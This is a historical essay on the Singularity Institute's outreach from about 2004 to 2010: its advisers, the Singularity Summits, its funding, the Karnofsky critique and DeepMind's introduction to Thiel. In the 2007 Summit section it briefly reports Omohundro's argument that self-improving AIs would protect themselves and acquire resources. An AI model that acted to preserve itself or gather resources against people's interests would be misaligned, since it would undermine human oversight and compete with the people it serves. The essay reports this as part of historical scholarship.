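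The institute stated the same purpose on its tax returns from 2000 to 2006, to create a "Friendly" AI, and changed it only in 2007. This is not conclusive, because a charity can copy the same sentence onto its return every year without much thought. The institute's writing from before the move is better evidence. It published a book-length work and a set of guidelines on Friendly AI in June 2001. The *Timeline* places Yudkowsky's realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality between 2000 and 2003. By May 2004, nine months before the move, the institute had a policy of not starting a dangerous AI project without proof that the outcome would be good.

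The institute continued to talk about accelerating the Singularity after it moved to California. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) had treated acceleration and safety as parts of one strategy, in which speeding up AI would bring the Singularity sooner and making AI Friendly would protect the result. In April 2006, more than a year after the move, the institute's website still stated the aim of accelerating the Singularity's arrival, which confused at least one reader.

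The story may have arisen because the institute moved in the same year that it said more in public about danger, and someone looking back could easily take the two for a single decision. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published in 2008, and the institute gave talks on AI and threats to human survival at Stanford and elsewhere.

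## Conferences, advisers and other outreach from the Bay Area

In September 2000, Brian Atkins was content to leave conferences and publicity to John Smart. By 2008 the institute was running a yearly conference, a blog and an interview series, and had well-known advisers. Its earlier choices had made this easier, since its manager had already helped organize a conference at Stanford, its staff now lived a short drive from the university, and Peter Thiel was giving it money.

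### The advisory board

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had considered an advisory board that would give the institute a reputation without governing it. The institute formed one in October 2004, seven months after announcing Emerson's appointment. The first two members were Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson.

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought academic standing. He co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his chapters on AI and risk, and spoke at the first Singularity Summit. Peterson brought the Foresight Institute's audience. Before that Summit, she urged readers of the institute's website to reserve a seat at once, because she had just heard booking numbers that suggested it would fill early.

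Ray Kurzweil became an adviser before the end of 2004. He had a popular website, and in 2005 he published *The Singularity Is Near*, a bestseller that introduced many readers to the institute's subject. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who wants medicine to repair the damage of aging, also became an adviser, but the date is uncertain. He was not among the announced speakers at any of the first three Summits. He may have helped the institute reach people interested in living longer, an audience it had already addressed in a talk at a life extension conference in 2005.

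Thiel became an adviser on 13 February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, six days before his first matching drive ended. Besides his donations, he brought a reputation as a shrewd investor. The blogger at Fight Aging! thought it hard to overstate how much his name would impress other rich people.

The institute seems to have rarely asked its advisers for advice. Muehlhauser (2012) recalled that he telephoned them when he became executive director in late 2011, and that most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. The board's membership may have changed by then, and some advisers, such as Thiel, may have been exceptions. But if his recollection is right, the advisers gave the institute names and audiences but little help with running a charity.

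Thiel's and Kurzweil's support was also a weaker endorsement of the institute's views than it appeared. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that people had cited the two men to him as impressive supporters. He had found no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after watching both speak at Summits, he thought they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to expect transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute because of the Summit or because they liked ambitious technology, not because they shared its concern with Friendly AI.

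### Stanford, 2006

The first Singularity Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about the relationship between people and computers, hosted it. According to the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4, the institute was one of six co-sponsors. Two of the others, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital and Kurzweil's website, belonged to members of the institute's advisory board. The remaining three were the design studio MINE, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen had founded in 2004.

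So did Bostrom, Peterson, Kurzweil and Thiel, four of the thirteen announced speakers. Yudkowsky, Max More of the Extropy Institute and John Smart, Emerson's former colleague, were also on the program. The other six speakers included Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, whose team had just won a $2 million race for driverless cars. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, was due to join from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

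Stanford's name probably helped attract such people, and they did not have to agree with the institute to take part. In the release, Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program noted that some people worked to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. Hofstadter called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. He told the audience that scientists would be "hugely irresponsible" if they did not seriously try to work out what was coming. Emerson quoted him at length in publicity for the next Summit.

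Admission was free, but visitors had to reserve a seat. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), a notice posted on an events website three days before the press release, listed about 1,800 seats. The username suggests that the poster was Michael Roy Ames, the volunteer who had set up the Canadian association. No attendance count or figure for the event's cost has turned up.

### San Francisco, 2007

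The institute organized the second Summit itself, on the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8–9 September 2007. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) offered SL4 readers $50 tickets that included two lunches and an evening reception. Emerson, who had helped run a conference in 2003, wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the price was low in order to attract a large audience.

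Reinhart was therefore wrong to write in *SIAI* that the Summit was free until 2008. The ticket sales also explain his finding that the institute first earned income from events in 2007.

Estimates of the audience differ. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason*, estimated "600 or so" people. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put attendance at about 1,000, including people from more than 40 media outlets. Unlike Bailey, Omohundro had some reason to prefer the higher number, because he was a speaker and by then a member of the advisory board. But Bailey may have been describing the hall at one moment, and Omohundro the total for both days.

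Ticket sales can't have covered the event's $101,577 cost. They would have brought in $50,000 if everyone had paid and Omohundro's attendance figure of 1,000 is right, or $30,000 if Bailey's figure of 600 is. Some people, at least the journalists with press passes, presumably got in free. The institute had to find the remaining $52,000 to $72,000 or more, roughly Yudkowsky's salary for the year, from donations or sponsors.

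The 2007 Singularity Summit had a stronger program than the 2006 one, at least on AI. The seventeen announced speakers included Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who founded iRobot, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig questioned whether progress was accelerating at all, pointing out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, and could therefore become dangerous competitors to humans. Thiel, the master of ceremonies, had said in the institute's news release that AI was taking longer than many people had expected, but that anyone who thought nothing important was happening was "living in a fantasy". He thus firmly supported discussing AI, without committing himself to the institute's approach.

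Bailey gave most of his article to other speakers' ideas but ended with the institute's work. He doubted that governments could stop people from building dangerous AIs in secret. If they couldn't, he wrote, everyone should hope for and support the institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first. A Summit in the Bay Area also made the front page of the San Francisco Chronicle, according to a Singularity Institute press release (2009) that does not give the year of the coverage.

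The Summit may have had a slower effect on Norvig. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell, first mentioned Friendly AI and Yudkowsky in its third edition, published in December 2009. There is no evidence that the Summit led to this, and either author could have read Yudkowsky's work online. But the Summit had put Norvig and Yudkowsky on the same program two years earlier, a connection that handing out flyers was unlikely to produce.

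### San Jose, 2008

The third Summit was smaller and lasted one day, 25 October 2008. It was held at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, which the organizers called "intimate". In *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, Bruce Klein (2008) told SL4 that registration was limited to 500. He sent the notice from an address at Novamente, Ben Goertzel's company, so he may have worked there, either as well as or instead of at the institute.

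The list of speakers had grown to 21 and included Vernor Vinge, whose essay had given the institute its central idea; Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research; Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer; and John Horgan, a science journalist known for his skepticism.

*Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* also lists fifteen partners for the event. Several had ties to the people on stage. Clarium was Thiel's and Novamente was Goertzel's. The speaker Peter Diamandis ran the X Prize Foundation, and another speaker, Nova Spivack, ran the company behind the website Twine. Glenn Zorpette was the executive editor of another partner, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Cartmell Holdings presumably belonged to Brian Cartmell, who had given the institute $75,000 the year before. The Summit thus gave the institute a way to keep donors and companies involved between fundraising drives.

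| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **City** | Stanford | San Francisco | San Jose |
| **Length** | One day | Two days | One day |
| **Host** | Symbolic Systems Program | The institute | The institute |
| **Announced speakers** | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| **Audience** | Unknown; about 1,800 seats | 600 to 1,000 | Unknown; limit of 500 registrations |
| **Ticket** | Free | $50 | Fee of unknown size |
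| **Cost** | Unknown | $101,577 | Unknown |

Reinhart wrote that the Summit's cost rose every year but that income from tickets and sponsors kept pace. If so, the single day in San Jose cost more than the two days in San Francisco, which is surprising for an event with at most 500 registrations. The accounts may not be reliable enough to settle this. According to Muehlhauser, the institute hardly tracked the cost of its big projects before September 2011, and the 2011 Summit was the only exception he knew of. Reinhart found that the Summit first made a surplus in 2010, so the institute probably ran it at a loss during Emerson's time.

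The institute described itself in milder terms over these three years. In the 2006 release, its main goal was "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI". In 2007 it promised first to further the science of safe advanced AI through research and development, and second to educate the public. By 2008 it was "studying the benefits and risks of advanced artificial intelligence systems". In its tax return for 2007, it still gave its purpose as developing such a system. The milder wording may reflect the audience more than any change of plan, because a body that studies AI is easier to present to Intel or *IEEE Spectrum* than one that intends to build a superintelligence.

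### Who founded the Summit

In April 2006, Emerson insisted that the Summit was a Stanford event but conceded to Fight Aging! that it was partly accurate to call the institute the driving force behind it. Sixteen months later, in the news release for the second Summit, he explained why AI needed wider discussion and added, "which is why I have created the summit".

A September 2008 press release listed Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders and called the institute the host organization. Emerson left the institute in early 2009. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a later page on the institute's website, lists MIRI in his place, alongside Kurzweil and Thiel, and Reinhart gave much the same list in 2011. All these later lists omit Todd Davies and the Symbolic Systems Program, although Davies opened the first Summit with Emerson and Thiel.

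Most of the disagreement is about what counts as founding the Summit. Stanford hosted the event and provided the hall, Thiel and Kurzweil lent their names and organizations, and Emerson was the institute's press contact and one of two moderators. Emerson had good reason to stress Stanford's role in 2006, since a university event would attract speakers who might not have come to one run by a small charity, and equally good reason to claim credit for the Summit once it was a success. His conference experience and later role make him the most likely organizer, but neither he nor the institute could have called it a Stanford event without Davies.

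### The blog, the interviews and the interns

The institute also published material online for people who did not attend its conferences. It put an introductory video on YouTube on 16 May 2007, six days after Emerson announced the $400,000 fundraising challenge. In July it published Yudkowsky's essay "The Power of Intelligence" on its blog. It began publishing interviews with researchers in August and widened the range of guests in March 2008. These projects cost little and gave newcomers something shorter to look at than *Creating Friendly AI*. No audience figures for them have turned up.

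Two programs in the summer of 2008 came closer to research. The institute started taking summer interns in June, and in July it and Novamente launched OpenCog under Goertzel's direction. Google's Summer of Code, a program that pays students to work on open-source software, funded eleven interns for OpenCog that summer. The institute had failed to assemble a programming team since 2004, but it now had these interns programming for a project it sponsored.

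But OpenCog was hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 policy of requiring proof of a good outcome before starting a dangerous AI project, and there is no sign that Goertzel offered such proof. Muehlhauser later said that many of the basic improvements he made cost less than earlier projects the institute had funded, such as Goertzel's research. OpenCog advanced Goertzel's work, but it took money and attention from the research that most donors probably knew the institute for.

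### The essays on Overcoming Bias

Robin Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became a regular writer there. Most of his essays explained how people reason badly and how they could do better. In late 2008 he and Hanson also debated at length on the blog how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky finished his series of essays, later known as the Sequences, in April 2009 on his new website LessWrong.

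Since 2003 Yudkowsky had wanted to attract programmers with a book on rationality. In an interview in about 2011, he said he had tried for years without success to involve other people in his AI research, and had concluded that he needed to teach the basics they would need to follow his arguments. Since then, he said, the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people.

This would make his essays a more important cause of the institute's growth than its address or its conferences. Yudkowsky was well placed to see who was turning up, but he was also judging his own work. His account does not fit the timing of the institute's income, which jumped during Thiel's first matching drive. That drive ended nine months before Overcoming Bias began. Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell accounted for most of the donations in 2007, and no source attributes their gifts to the essays.

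His claim is more convincing for recruits. According to the *Timeline*, many people who joined the Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009, had first found the institute through LessWrong. Someone who had read hundreds of pages on reasoning was also a better prospect than someone who had enjoyed a talk by Kurzweil. But the essays and the location could complement each other, since readers elsewhere who discovered the institute online had to come to California to work with it in person. Marcello, a Stanford student who joined Yudkowsky in the summers, was one of the few people who did technical research with him.

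### Outreach ahead of research

Karnofsky published his critique in May 2012, after GiveWell had received repeated requests to evaluate the institute. He thought its activities did not match its goals. It wanted to build a Friendly AI, or at least develop a theory that others could use to build one, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on other things and published little for a group of their size. He named LessWrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's plans for popular books as distractions, but did not single out the Summit.

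He didn't think the institute was much good at outreach either. It had written an enormous amount and wanted to make people aware of the risks of AI, but he could find no clear answer to his main objections. One was that it had ignored the possibility of AI that works like a map program, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. He also criticized its management and was bothered by the theft discovered in 2009, which had cost it an amount equal to 22 percent of that year's budget. He advised against giving it money for the time being.

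Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed. He thought Karnofsky was right about the institute's past competence. He thought some of the other objections were mistaken, but that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. In his reply, he listed what it had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. It had also ignored its accountant's recommendations. He said lack of money was no excuse, because many of the remedies were cheap and could be found in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

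Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he had not been able to run the institute and had known it. He had hoped others would run it while he worked on Friendly AI or wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. He thought the institute had survived only because it had enough funding to take risks on people. A commenter who had worked with several other charities was more forgiving, saying that in his experience small charities often take years to grow from a group of friends into a properly managed organization.

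Most of this evidence is about a later period. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, two years after Emerson left, so he saw the institute under Michael Vassar and learned about earlier years from others. Some of his complaints don't fit 2008 well. He described "very little communication" with supporters, but Emerson had started newsletters, raised funds on a schedule and answered critics in public. Muehlhauser also had a reason to make the past look bad, since he was asking people to donate because of the improvements he had made.

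Other complaints probably do apply to 2008. Muehlhauser credited Amy Willey Labenz, who joined in 2009, with building a "real" board and starting monthly board meetings in February 2010. This suggests that the directors had supervised Emerson only loosely. There is also no sign that the institute tracked the costs of its early Summits more carefully than those of later ones.

In *SIAI*, Reinhart listed the institute's milestones by year. For 2005 he included an essay by Yudkowsky and the book chapters. For 2006 to 2008 he listed the Summits, fundraising, the blog, the interviews, the video and the interns, but no research publications. In 2009 there were several papers. The list is incomplete, and it leaves out both OpenCog and Yudkowsky's unpublished work. Yudkowsky mentioned a year of research with Marcello but did not say when it took place. Still, a donor looking for research in 2008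 would have found very little that was new, so Karnofsky's complaint about output is fair for that year too.

The institute might have struggled to hire more researchers in 2007, even with the money it spent on the Summit. It had been advertising for people since 2004 without success, and publicity was one way to find them. Its failure to keep a good record of whether the publicity worked is harder to defend.

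### DeepMind and the 2010 Summit

The Summit later helped the founders of DeepMind meet Thiel. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the founders went to the United States to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind reach Thiel.

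According to an article on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, Hassabis nervously announced his interest in AGI to a conference on San Francisco Bay in August 2010. That date also fits the institute's 2010 Summit, held in San Francisco on 14–15 August.

Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's home. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders the next day. Hassabis said he had been preparing for a year, so he might have found another way to reach Thiel without the Summit. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million in the company, eighteen times what he had given the institute in 2007.
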